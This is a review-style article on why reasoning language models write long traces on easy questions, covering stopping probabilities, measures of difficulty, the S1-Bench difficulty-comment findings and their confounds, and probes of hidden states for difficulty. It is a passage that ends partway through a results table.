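# Difficulty awareness and reasoning length in language models

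## Reasoning traces, stopping, and what counts as an easy question

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before giving a final answer. Early examples include OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025). This reasoning improves accuracy on hard problems in mathematics and programming, but the models also produce it on questions that hardly need it, which adds time and expense. Difficulty awareness means information about how hard a question is, whether it appears in the model's output or researchers have to recover it from the model's internal states. The term does not imply that the model has experiences. It is puzzling that models often have this information yet still reason at length on easy questions.

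*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a response from DeepSeek-R1-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to the question "What is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The model began its reasoning by remarking that the question seemed "pretty straightforward". It then counted apples, counted fingers, moved along a number line, added the numbers in reverse order, and tried oranges and bananas. The paper marks eleven separate solutions in the response. The first reached the answer, 5, in 158 tokens, and the whole response was 936 tokens long.

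### Tokens, traces and stopping

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. To generate each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. The software then draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. The trace is the reasoning text before the final answer, and researchers measure its length in tokens. A special end-of-thinking token closes the trace, and the model then writes its final answer.

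No separate component decides that the model has reasoned enough. The end-of-thinking token is one more entry in the vocabulary, and it competes with all the others at each step. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, write the probability of stopping after a given stretch of text as

$$p(t) = \pi(\text{end-of-thinking} \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\pi$ is the model's next-token distribution. If the draw falls on "Wait" or "Alternatively" instead, the trace goes on. According to *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), the marker comes at the end of a reasoning step and not at arbitrary positions, so the real choices fall at the breaks between steps. A model that stopped with a probability of one in ten at every break would write ten steps on average, whether the question was 2 plus 3 or an olympiad problem. Unless the steps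 themselves shrink, traces can be shorter on easy questions only if this probability is higher there.

The end-of-thinking token can rank very low among candidate next tokens for much of a reasoning trace. *SyncThink* (2026) tracked its rank while models worked through BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Once a trace was about 60% complete, cutting it off and taking the answer barely reduced accuracy. The token still ranked around thousandth at that point, and it began to rise steadily only when the model moved to its conclusion.

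These habits come from training, which usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce long worked traces token by token, often ones written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts questions with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) describes the reward as a rule applied to the outcome, such as a yes-or-no score for the final answer to a mathematics problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the combination to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced unstructured text in a mixture of languages, and that starting with supervised fine-tuning fixed this. The same survey lists overthinking, meaning reasoning that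 continues after it has stopped improving the answer, among the side effects.

Both training stages affect when a model stops. Brown and colleagues split the ordinary imitation loss at each non-final token into $-\log(1-p(t))$, which trains the model not to stop there, and $-\log q$, which trains it to choose the next token. A 2,000-token trace therefore trains the model to continue about 2,000 times and to stop only once. Rewarding only correct answers does little to correct this imbalance, because a correct answer earns the same reward after 200 tokens as after 20,000.

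### The first study of overthinking

Chen and colleagues published their paper in December 2024, a few months after the first reasoning models appeared, so its numbers are dated. They found that "o1-like" models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to answer 2 plus 3, or roughly twenty times as many. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens and had the correct answer after 39. The paper calculates "outcome efficiency" by dividing the number of tokens up to the first correct answer by the total number in the response, which gives 39/901, or 4.3%, in this case.

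The pattern held beyond a single simple sum. On ASDIV, a set of elementary-school word problems, QwQ used 742 tokens per question for 96.9% accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, used 166 for 95.6%. When the o1-like models answered correctly, their first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases. They also went through more rounds of solution on easy problems than on hard ones. On the two easiest levels of the competition set MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 rounds, against 3.0 on the two hardest. Total tokens still rose with difficulty, so length did track difficulty to some degree.

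The efficiency measure is too harsh because it counts every check after the first correct answer as waste, while the paper's own experiments show that a check can help preserve accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ towards responses that ended at the first correct solution, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. Keeping one further solution as a check brought it back to 92.8%, with 1,331 tokens instead of the original 2,408. On the much harder 2024 AIME, an American invitational contest, the same method nearly halved the tokens and lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 43.3%, but that difference is only one problem out of thirty, too small to support a conclusion.

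Later, *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) extended the measurements from mathematics to other domains, and Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) built S1-Bench, a benchmark of very simple questions such as "What's two plus three?" In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, they used it to compare the models' remarks about difficulty with the length of their responses.

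### Three meanings of "easy"

Chen and colleagues ranked their test sets by the school level at which pupils would meet such problems. This is a reasonable way to define an easy question, but researchers use at least two others, and the claim that models overthink easy questions means something different under each.

The standard way to estimate human difficulty, or how hard a question is for people, is item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It assigns each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, so a person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Fitting the model to a table of results gives estimates of both abilities and difficulties. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied the method to results from the American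 Mathematics Competitions, so their estimates measure difficulty for secondary-school students who chose to enter a mathematics contest.

Scores from item response theory can also describe how hard questions are for language models rather than people. Ding and colleagues had no human results for three other question sets, so they fitted the item response model to language models' results. They then checked the difficulty ranking against human judges who compared pairs of questions. Agreement was 94% on grade-school arithmetic but only about 73% on two sets of science and common-sense questions.

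Model difficulty is how likely a particular model is to fail. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimate it by letting the model try the same question $K$ times:

$$\hat{s}(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = y^*]$$

Here $a_k$ is the answer on attempt $k$, $y^*$ is the correct answer, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A low $\hat{s}$ marks a question that is hard for this model. The estimate gets more precise as $K$ grows. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 50 attempts per question for small models and five for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If the true rate is one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 attempts and 22 with five. Measured difficulty also depends on what counts as success. Under the common "Pass@5" rule, a question passes if any of five attempts succeeds, so one that the model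 gets right half the time passes about 97% of the time.

A question can also be easy because it needs little reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define difficulty as the length of the shortest prefix, or opening portion, of the trace from which the model answers correctly. They split a trace into steps $u_1, \dots, u_N$ at the line breaks, cut it after each step, and append a fixed sentence that makes the model answer at once. The required reasoning is the smallest $i$ for which this forced answer is correct after $u_1, \dots, u_i$. It is zero if the model can answer correctly with no trace, and undefined if no prefix works. They reject average trace length as a measure of difficulty because overthinking inflates it, and Pass@K because it depends on sampling.

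By this definition, many benchmark questions need almost no reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues worked mostly with models that answer questions about images. One of them, R1-VL, scored 79.6% on the diagram questions of the AI2D benchmark with no trace and 80.3% with its full trace. But on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with figures, it scored 26.2% without the trace and 52.8% with it.

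Under this definition, a prefix can count as sufficient because of a lucky guess at an early cut. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck explained their results, the models should have lost correct answers more often on multiple-choice questions, where guesses are more likely to be right. Instead, they lost them about twice as often on free-form questions. This is suggestive, but it does not remove the bias from picking the earliest success among many tries. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by sampling several answers at every cut, computing the share that are correct, and taking the shortest prefix that reaches the highest share. Its "overthinking ratio" is the fraction of the trace beyond that point. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*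 (2026) instead looks for the first sentence by which the trace itself contains a correct answer, and sensibly cautions that the text after it may not all be redundant.

A question can be easy for people and hard for a model. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Few people hesitate to say "drive", because the car has to be there. When Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the bare question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times, every reply was wrong, so $\hat{s} = 0$, though twenty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. With instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering, the model succeeded 17 times in 20. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models without any trace, by comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the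 immediate answer. Six preferred walking under all six phrasings, so for those models the question was hard and zero reasoning was not enough. Conversely, gpt-oss-20b solves many competition problems that are hard for people according to Lugoloobi and colleagues' data.

### What "the model knew it was easy" can mean

Saying that the model knew the 2-plus-3 question was easy makes three claims, which need separate evidence.

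One claim is that the model writes that the question is easy. A remark about difficulty before the reasoning proper begins is a difficulty comment, and a reader can check for one just by reading the trace. Such comments are the weakest evidence of difficulty awareness, because a model that learned from traces with similar openings may reproduce them as a matter of style. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) prints a reply that correctly calls the car-wash question "trickier than it sounds" but then wrongly recommends walking.

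Another claim is that the model's hidden states encode how easy the question is. Hidden states are the lists of numbers, one list per token at each layer, that the model computes on the way to its next-token probabilities. Researchers test the claim by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property, here difficulty, from hidden states. The usual probe is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and training it doesn't change the language model. Lugoloobi and colleagues take the hidden states at the last tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything, fit the probe on questions whose difficulty they know, and test it on questions it has not seen. If the probe predicts well on the new questions, the hidden states contained information about difficulty before the trace began. Lugoloobi and Russell point out that this information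 can be present even though models do badly when asked directly to rate a question's difficulty. A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses this information to compute $p(t)$.

The remaining claim, that the model already has the answer, can be tested by cutting its reasoning short and forcing it to answer. A correct answer can mislead, because the researcher has the answer key and the model does not. Brown and colleagues describe a pie-chart problem on which Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, reached the correct 107 degrees at token 1,235, moved to 106, and returned to 107 for good only at token 1,573. An observer could have safely stopped it at token 1,235, but the model had less reason to stop there because its answer had not yet settled, meaning that it still changed at later cuts.

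The gap between awareness and behaviour is a mismatch between trace length and either the difficulty comment, the difficulty that a probe recovers, or the point at which the answer is available. Its size depends on which of these a study uses. With comments, the test is whether traces that open with "this is simple" are shorter than the rest. With probes, it is whether length rises with predicted difficulty. With forced answers, the gap is the number of tokens after the sufficient prefix. In DeepSeek-R1-Preview's response to 2 plus 3, about 780 tokens follow the first complete solution, and the model might well have answered 5 if forced to stop before the trace mentioned apples.

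## What models say about difficulty and how much they then write

Researchers can compare a model's comments about difficulty with the length of its responses using only the text it writes. Zhang and colleagues did this in April 2025 for 28 reasoning models and found that most of them wrote more after calling a question easy. They described this as a gap between the models' sense of difficulty and their behaviour. They later revised the paper, changing the title and some of the models, so some of the figures below exist in two versions.

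### 422 questions that small models always get right

The S1-Bench benchmark covers 28 types of question in four categories. Reasoning questions include "How many minutes equal 120 seconds?", and knowledge questions include "Which is the largest continent on Earth?" Instruction-following questions ask the model to produce something like a four-digit number. Analysis questions ask it to classify a short text, for example by deciding whether "I hate rainy days" expresses a positive or negative emotion.

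Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B drafted 100 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese for each candidate type. Three graduate students and two other language models then checked that every question was clear, contained no trap, and had an answer that was unique or easy to verify. The students decided together what to keep, change or drop.

Models can still get questions wrong that look easy to people, such as the car-wash question, so the researchers added a second filter. Four conventional models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google, answered each question ten times at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most probable one. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the answers. A question entered the benchmark only if all 30 answers from a model were correct. Otherwise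 a language model simplified the question and it went through the filter again, up to three times. This left 220 English and 202 Chinese questions with an average length of about 14 tokens.

These questions are easy in two of the senses set out earlier. People find them easy, though the evidence for this is three students' judgement, not test results. They are also easy for four small models that write no trace. The researchers chose questions that these models would answer correctly, so the models' perfect scores are weak evidence on their own. Five larger conventional models that were not part of this filter scored at least 99.7%, which is somewhat stronger evidence, although one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, had drafted questions and a version of another, DeepSeek-V3, had helped to check them.

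### Where the extra tokens go

Each reasoning model answered every question five times. The small conventional models used 42 tokens per response on average. In the revised paper, the reasoning models used 13.8 times as many, though the commercial ones used comparatively few, at about three times or more. The original version, which had a different mix of models, reported 15.5 times as many, or about 650 tokens.

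Those ratios compare different models, which may write more or less for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch the trace off. Qwen3-8B was almost perfectly accurate either way, but it averaged about 91 tokens without a trace and 658 with one. That roughly sevenfold increase is still large for questions of this kind.

The original paper breaks the token counts down by category and language:

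| Category | Small models, English | Reasoning models, English | Small models, Chinese | Reasoning models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 75 | 809 | 48 | 696 |
| Knowledge | 42 | 766 | 38 | 546 |
| Instruction following | 8 | 785 | 12 | 678 |
| Analysis | 54 | 592 | 30 | 482 |

Instruction following has the largest ratio, 96 times in English, mainly because a small model can reply to "output a four-digit number" in a few tokens. Zhang and colleagues also noticed in the traces that, because requests like this have many correct answers, the models kept looking for others after finding one. Tencent's Hunyuan-T1, asked in Chinese for an English animal name of three letters, went through cat, dog, fox, ant, rat and cow, checked their spelling, considered which the user would prefer, and answered "Wolf", which has four letters.

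Length depends much more on a model's family than on its size. The Qwen3 models averaged 583 to 702 tokens, although the largest has nearly 140 times as many parameters as the smallest. Six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, by training smaller models on its traces, averaged 430 to 490. The s1.1 models, which started from similar Alibaba models but were trained on only 1,000 worked traces, averaged 711 to 998. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on so few examples leads a model to imitate long reasoning superficially. That explanation is a guess, but the clustering by family is good evidence that much of a model's response length comes from its training, whatever the question.

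To find out what the traces contained, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, mark each point where a trace explicitly reached the correct answer. They counted the text up to each mark as one solution round. The first round was longer than a small model's entire response, but its length was similar across reasoning models and made up only a small part of the total. Most of the extra length came from later rounds, and the models with the longest traces had the most rounds.

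A "round" here can be very small. The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 include a worked example for the equation $x + 3 = 8$, with a mark after each of four steps: the subtraction that gives 5, a check by substitution, a calculation backwards from 8, and the boxed answer. Rounds therefore include checks and restatements as well as fresh solutions. Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that a single check can be useful.

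Zhang and colleagues also tried to show that traces become more repetitive as they go on. They cut each trace into 15 equal segments, converted each segment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and recorded its greatest similarity to any earlier segment. This similarity rose through the trace, but later segments have more earlier ones to match, so it would tend to rise even if the text did not become more repetitive. The count of solution rounds is therefore better evidence.

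Extra reasoning sometimes hurt accuracy on questions this simple. The smallest distilled DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 81% of the time but got all five attempts right on only 54.5% of the questions. One s1.1 model correctly added 1.5 and 3.5 and confirmed the result by treating the numbers as dollars. In a further check, it added 10 and 35 instead of 15 and 35, and it answered 4.5.

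### The difficulty-comment experiment

Some traces begin with a remark about how difficult the question is, which Zhang and colleagues originally called a "gut moment". To count these remarks, they had a judge model sort the text before each response's first blank line into one of four classes: easy, neutral, difficult, or no comment. They told the judge to use the first remark about difficulty, even if a later one contradicted it.

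"Simple", "basic" and "straightforward" counted as easy, while "not hard" and "not complex" counted as neutral. The easy class also includes remarks that the model qualified at once. In one example from the instructions, a model calls 2 plus 3 "very simple" but adds that it might confuse someone just starting to learn mathematics, and the correct label is "easy".

Three of the researchers reviewed 200 responses by hand to test the judging. GPT-4o's labels were right 98% of the time, DeepSeek-V3's 97.5% and Qwen2.5-72B's 94.5%. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for what chance would produce:

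$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.70. If that kappa and the 98% agreement come from the same comparison, $p_e$ must be about 0.93, which means nearly all the responses fell into one class, presumably "no comment". The judge was clearly good at recognising responses without a comment, but the sample must have contained few responses with one, so it is a weak test of whether the judge can tell "easy" from "neutral" or "difficult".

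Comments about question difficulty were most evident in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Light-R1 families and in Hunyuan-T1. Three of the four Light-R1 models are distilled DeepSeek models with further training. Qwen models often called questions simple, while the distilled DeepSeek models made a wider range of remarks. Both the Qwen and DeepSeek families commented more in Chinese than in English. Across models, comments were most frequent on reasoning questions and rare on analysis questions, except among the distilled DeepSeek models.

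The researchers then compared the average length of each model's "easy" responses with the average length of all its responses. If a model acted on its own remark, the easy responses should have been shorter. In the revised paper, 18 of 23 models wrote longer responses when they had called the question easy. The original count was 21 of 28, and only one model, Light-R1-32B, showed a noticeable decrease. These counts are slightly weaker evidence than they appear because many of the models are related. Of the 23 open-weight models, seven come from Alibaba, and ten are either DeepSeek's own or further-trained versions of its distilled models.

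Zhang and colleagues' explanation is self-doubt: a model recognises that a question is simple but lacks confidence, and so it keeps checking. They base this on measurements of entropy in three models. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and high when many tokens are about equally likely. High entropy could accompany doubt about the answer, but it could also come from the choice of wording. A model that is confident the answer is 5 may still split its probability among "So", "Therefore" and "Let me" as the next word, which raises the entropy. Cutting the reasoning off at several points and forcing an answer each time would test for doubt more directly. The answers should vary if the model is uncertain and stay the same if it is merely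 long-winded.

### Whether the comparison supports the conclusion

The averages for "easy" responses and for all responses cover different mixes of questions. Models comment on difficulty mostly when answering reasoning questions, which get long answers with or without a comment. Responses with a comment could therefore be longer on average even if they were always shorter than responses without one to the same question.

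Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to reasoning questions and 100 to analysis questions:

| | Responses with an "easy" comment | Average tokens | Responses without | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | 60 | 780 | 40 | 830 |
| Analysis questions | 10 | 480 | 90 | 500 |

In each row, the responses with a comment are shorter, by 50 tokens for reasoning questions and 20 for analysis questions. But the 70 commented responses average $(60 \times 780 + 10 \times 480)/70 \approx 737$ tokens, while all 200 average 649. The experiment's method would therefore show this model writing 88 tokens more when it calls a question easy. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

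*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions need longer reasoning, but that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones are more often correct. The relationship between length and difficulty across questions therefore doesn't show which attempt at a given question to prefer.

Whether S1-Bench contains such a reversal depends on the model. The original token counts allow a rough check for the Qwen family, whose models often call questions simple and do so more often in Chinese. All seven Qwen reasoning models wrote longer responses to Chinese reasoning questions than their averages over the whole benchmark, by 14% to 25%. If every comment that a question was easy fell on a Chinese reasoning question, the responses with comments would be that much longer than average even if commenting had no connection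 with length. The real mixture is surely less extreme, but self-doubt isn't needed to explain a modest increase in the Qwen models.

If the distilled DeepSeek models' easy responses were longer, the mix of question categories does not explain why. Four of the six models wrote shorter responses to Chinese reasoning questions than their overall average, and none wrote its longest English responses to reasoning questions. They also comment on analysis questions more than other models do.

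Response length also varied by language. The reasoning models averaged 718 tokens in English and 577 in Chinese, and 23 of the original 28 wrote more in English. A model that comments mainly in Chinese should have shorter commented responses for that reason alone, which works against the effect of the question categories. The net effect could be in either direction, and only comparing responses to the same questions can determine it.

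Even the number of Chinese comments is in some doubt. The appendix lists the most common sentence in each class. In Chinese, the most common sentence calling a question easy means "this question looks quite simple", and it appears 308 times. The most common one calling a question difficult means "this question looks a bit complicated", and it also appears 308 times. The English counts are 36 for the most common easy remark, "that seems straightforward", and seven for the most common difficult one. The identical Chinese counts may be a coincidence, but a copying error is more likely. Both versions of the paper give the same pair. If the second 308 is correct, the models' most common Chinese sentence calling a question complicated appeared as often as their most common one calling it simple, on a benchmark made up entirely of simple questions.

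Even with better matching, the experiment could not show that a model ignores difficulty, because every question in S1-Bench is easy and the test would need hard ones too. A model might write 700 tokens on all easy questions and 5,000 on hard ones. Its length would then follow difficulty quite well, but its comments that a question is easy would have no relation to length within the benchmark, since they apply equally to every question there. The experiment can show that such a comment does not make a model brief.

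### What a paired design would show

A paired design would hold the question fixed. Because models choose tokens at random, the same model answering the same question a hundred times might open with "this looks simple" in 30 traces and go straight to work in the other 70. For each question $q$, a researcher would subtract the average length without the comment from the average length with it, and then average the differences over the set $Q$ of questions where both kinds occur:

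$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar{L}_q^{\text{comment}} - \bar{L}_q^{\text{none}}\right)$$

A negative $\Delta$ would mean that traces with the comment are shorter than traces without it on the same question, so question category and language could not explain the difference. If each category in the invented example were a single question, $\Delta$ would be −35 tokens, whereas the comparison with the overall average gave +88. The S1-Bench data would already allow a rough estimate of $\Delta$, since each model answered every question five times. Each question where the comment appears in some of a model's five responses but not in others could contribute a difference.

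This still doesn't show whether the comment has any effect, because traces with a comment may differ in other ways from the first word on. A researcher could test this by writing the comment into the trace, letting the model continue, and comparing the result with traces that begin with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "this is a question about addition".

No published study appears to have done either of these things with difficulty comments. *DiffAdapt* (2025), a method for matching effort to difficulty, comes close to the second. For problems it classes as easy, it inserts "This looks straightforward" into the trace, along with an instruction to solve the problem directly while double-checking. But it also lowers the temperature and caps the response at 40% of the usual maximum, so any reduction in length could come from the cap.

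*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) provides part of the method needed to test whether a model's comments about difficulty go with longer or shorter traces. It measures how many standard deviations each response's length is from the average length of correct responses to the same question. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at nearly every length and fell slightly only for the longest responses. So if calling these questions easy does go with longer or shorter traces, the main consequence is the amount of compute used.

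The closest thing to a paired experiment tested opening words that don't express a judgement of difficulty. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made three distilled DeepSeek models answer the same questions starting with each of "Okay", "Alright", "To" and "First", the words that usually open their traces. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First".

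They then tested whether the first word matters only because it leads to different text. They took the first 200 tokens of a trace that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed the first token to "To" or "First", left the other 199 alone, and let the model continue. On grade-school word problems, the smallest model wrote another 1,461 tokens on average after the original opening. When the first token was changed to "To", it wrote 419, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The opposite change, from a short opening to "Okay", raised the remaining text from 48 tokens to 510. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, "Okay" raised the remainder only from 43 to 75 tokens, and on programming problems a short opening cut the remainder by just 5% to 13%.

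Later tokens can depend on the first because the model computes each new token using attention, which gives every earlier token some weight. Liu and colleagues found that the first word strongly influenced predictions at only a small share of positions. When they blocked attention to the first word at those positions, the difference in length between outputs beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%.

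A paired comparison of difficulty comments must match the opening word as well as the question. In the sample responses that Zhang and colleagues show their judge, the easy remark follows an opening such as "Hmm, the user is asking". If models that open this way tend both to comment on difficulty and to write at length, the comments will be associated with long traces even if they don't make the traces longer.

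### A learned opening phrase

If difficulty comments are only learned style, they may have little or no bearing on what follows. Models do learn set openings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mid-Think* that traces from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models commonly begin with "Okay", and that later developers train on such traces, so the habit passes to new models. A model trained on traces that began "We need" begins its own traces the same way.

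These openings can also trigger longer reasoning. Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning trace switched off, and it scored 83.2% on MATH500 with about 1,000 tokens per response. When they combined the signals for reasoning and for not reasoning, and began the text after them with "Okay", accuracy rose to 92.3% and length to about 2,750 tokens. Using "We" instead had almost no effect, at 82.2% and 1,100 tokens, but "We" did trigger longer reasoning in the model trained on traces beginning "We need". So an opening word's effect comes from the text that followed it in training, and its ordinary meaning matters little.

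A remark like "this looks simple" could work the same way. If the training traces continued for hundreds of tokens after it, a model trained on them would have learned to do the same. The evidence in S1-Bench fits this account fairly well. Comments cluster by model family, and one fixed Chinese sentence accounts for 308 of them. The most common English remark in the difficult class, "percentages can sometimes be tricky", is about percentages in general, not the question at hand.

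A stock phrase can still carry information about difficulty if a model uses it more often on easy questions than on hard ones. A simple check would be to count how often a model opens with the phrase on S1-Bench and on olympiad problems. If the phrase were much rarer on olympiad problems, it would reflect difficulty, regardless of how much the model then wrote, whereas equal rates would mean it was a habit of style. Zhang and colleagues' probe of hidden states avoids the problem of wording because it doesn't depend on the model making a remark.

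## Difficulty signals inside the model

To build a difficulty probe, researchers first choose which layer and token position to read hidden states from. Chat templates add a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. These tokens are the same for every question, so any difference in their hidden states comes from the question. They are also the last tokens the model processes before it starts writing. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a separate probe at each of these positions in every layer and kept the best one for each model, usually from a middle layer at the last token.

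If $h$ is the list of numbers at the chosen position and layer, the probe's difficulty estimate is

$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}h + b$$

The fitting procedure picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the squared error on questions of known difficulty $y$, usually with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A 7-billion-parameter model typically represents each token with about 3,600 numbers, and a probe assigns a weight to each one. With more weights than training questions, a probe without a regularization penalty can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so it should be judged only by its performance on held-out questions. Lugoloobi and Russell split the 500 questions in each dataset into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four.

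They scored the probes by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the questions by estimated difficulty with their order by true difficulty. If $d_i$ is the difference between question $i$'s two ranks and no ranks are tied, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relation. For roughly bell-shaped data, 0.88 means that the probe ranks the harder of two randomly chosen questions as harder about 85% of the time.

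Hidden states contain the whole question, so a probe might rank questions only by their length or vocabulary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of internal information only as far as it beats a classifier that uses features of the prompt alone. On the AMC competition questions, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that question length had a correlation of 0.15 with human difficulty. A word count that gives more weight to words that are rare across the question set reached 0.72 to 0.74, and the probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. Hidden states add some information, but the wording alone gives most of the ranking.

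### Sixty models and competition questions

Lugoloobi and Russell probed 60 models, mostly from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Correlations with human difficulty on AMC questions ranged from 0.82, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 0.88, for a distilled DeepSeek model with 70 billion. They describe the improvement with size as a power law, $1-\rho = C N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is 0.045 for AMC questions. At that exponent, halving the gap to a perfect correlation would require a model about five million times as large. A half-billion-parameter model presumably solves few competition problems, so a model can carry information about how hard people find a question without being able to answer it.

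The signal doesn't come from reasoning training either. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no chat training, reached 0.860, compared with 0.864 for the chat version and 0.871 for the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the base version.

The best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.81 on Codeforces programming problems, whose difficulty scores also come from people's results, but only 0.58 on grade-school word problems, whose scores come from language models' results. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. However, the two sets of problems differ in their questions as well as their labels, and the grade-school problems probably cover a narrower range of difficulty, which lowers any rank correlation. Lugoloobi and colleagues later tested both kinds of label on one set of questions and again found that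 models encoded human difficulty better.

Reinforcement learning could in principle erase the difficulty signal. To test this, Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small conventional model, on 8,890 mathematics problems with GRPO, a method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. They fitted new probes to the model saved after each training step. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. The AMC probe held steady or improved, while the grade-school probe's correlation fell by up to half in the early and middle layers.

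With the overall trend across training removed, steps with a stronger AMC probe also had higher accuracy, and steps with a stronger grade-school probe had slightly lower accuracy. The reported significance levels are too optimistic because neighbouring steps of a single run are far from independent. Still, the run shows that rewarding correct answers need not destroy information about human difficulty, at least in one small model.

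### Attention heads and entropy

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tried to find which parts of a model produce the signal. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, and each contributes part of a layer's output. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on DeepMath, a set of olympiad-style problems with human difficulty ratings. They then switched off every head in a layer except one and measured how far that head's output pointed along the probe's weights. A head's score is the difference between its average on hard problems (level 9) and on easy ones (level 3):

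$$\Delta^{(i)}=\bar{s}^{(i)}_{\text{hard}}-\bar{s}^{(i)}_{\text{easy}}$$

In the last layer of the conventional model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four attention heads leaned towards easy problems and four towards hard ones. In DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the easy heads leaned towards hard problems instead, which Lee and colleagues attribute to distillation. But Zhang and colleagues list the distilled model as built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the difference may have existed before distillation. A Llama model showed no clear pattern.

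In the ablation test, Lee and colleagues doubled the output of the hard heads and multiplied that of the easy heads by 0.1. This raised the probe's average estimate for level 3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8, while the reverse change lowered it from 2.7 to 1.6. These results were close to guaranteed, because the team had chosen the heads by how they pushed the output along the probe's weights and then measured the effect with the same probe.

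A revised version of the paper has a better test. It selects heads on one part of the data, evaluates on another with a separately trained probe, and compares the chosen heads with random heads and with heads of similar activation strength. The figures are changes in estimated difficulty:

| Push | Heads | Qwen | Distilled DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards easy | Chosen | −0.14 | −0.65 | −0.27 |
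| Towards easy | Similar strength | −0.16 | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| Towards easy | Random | −0.37 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Towards hard | Chosen | −0.05 | +0.38 | 0.00 |
| Towards hard | Similar strength | +0.06 | +0.83 | −0.03 |
| Towards hard | Random | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.08 |

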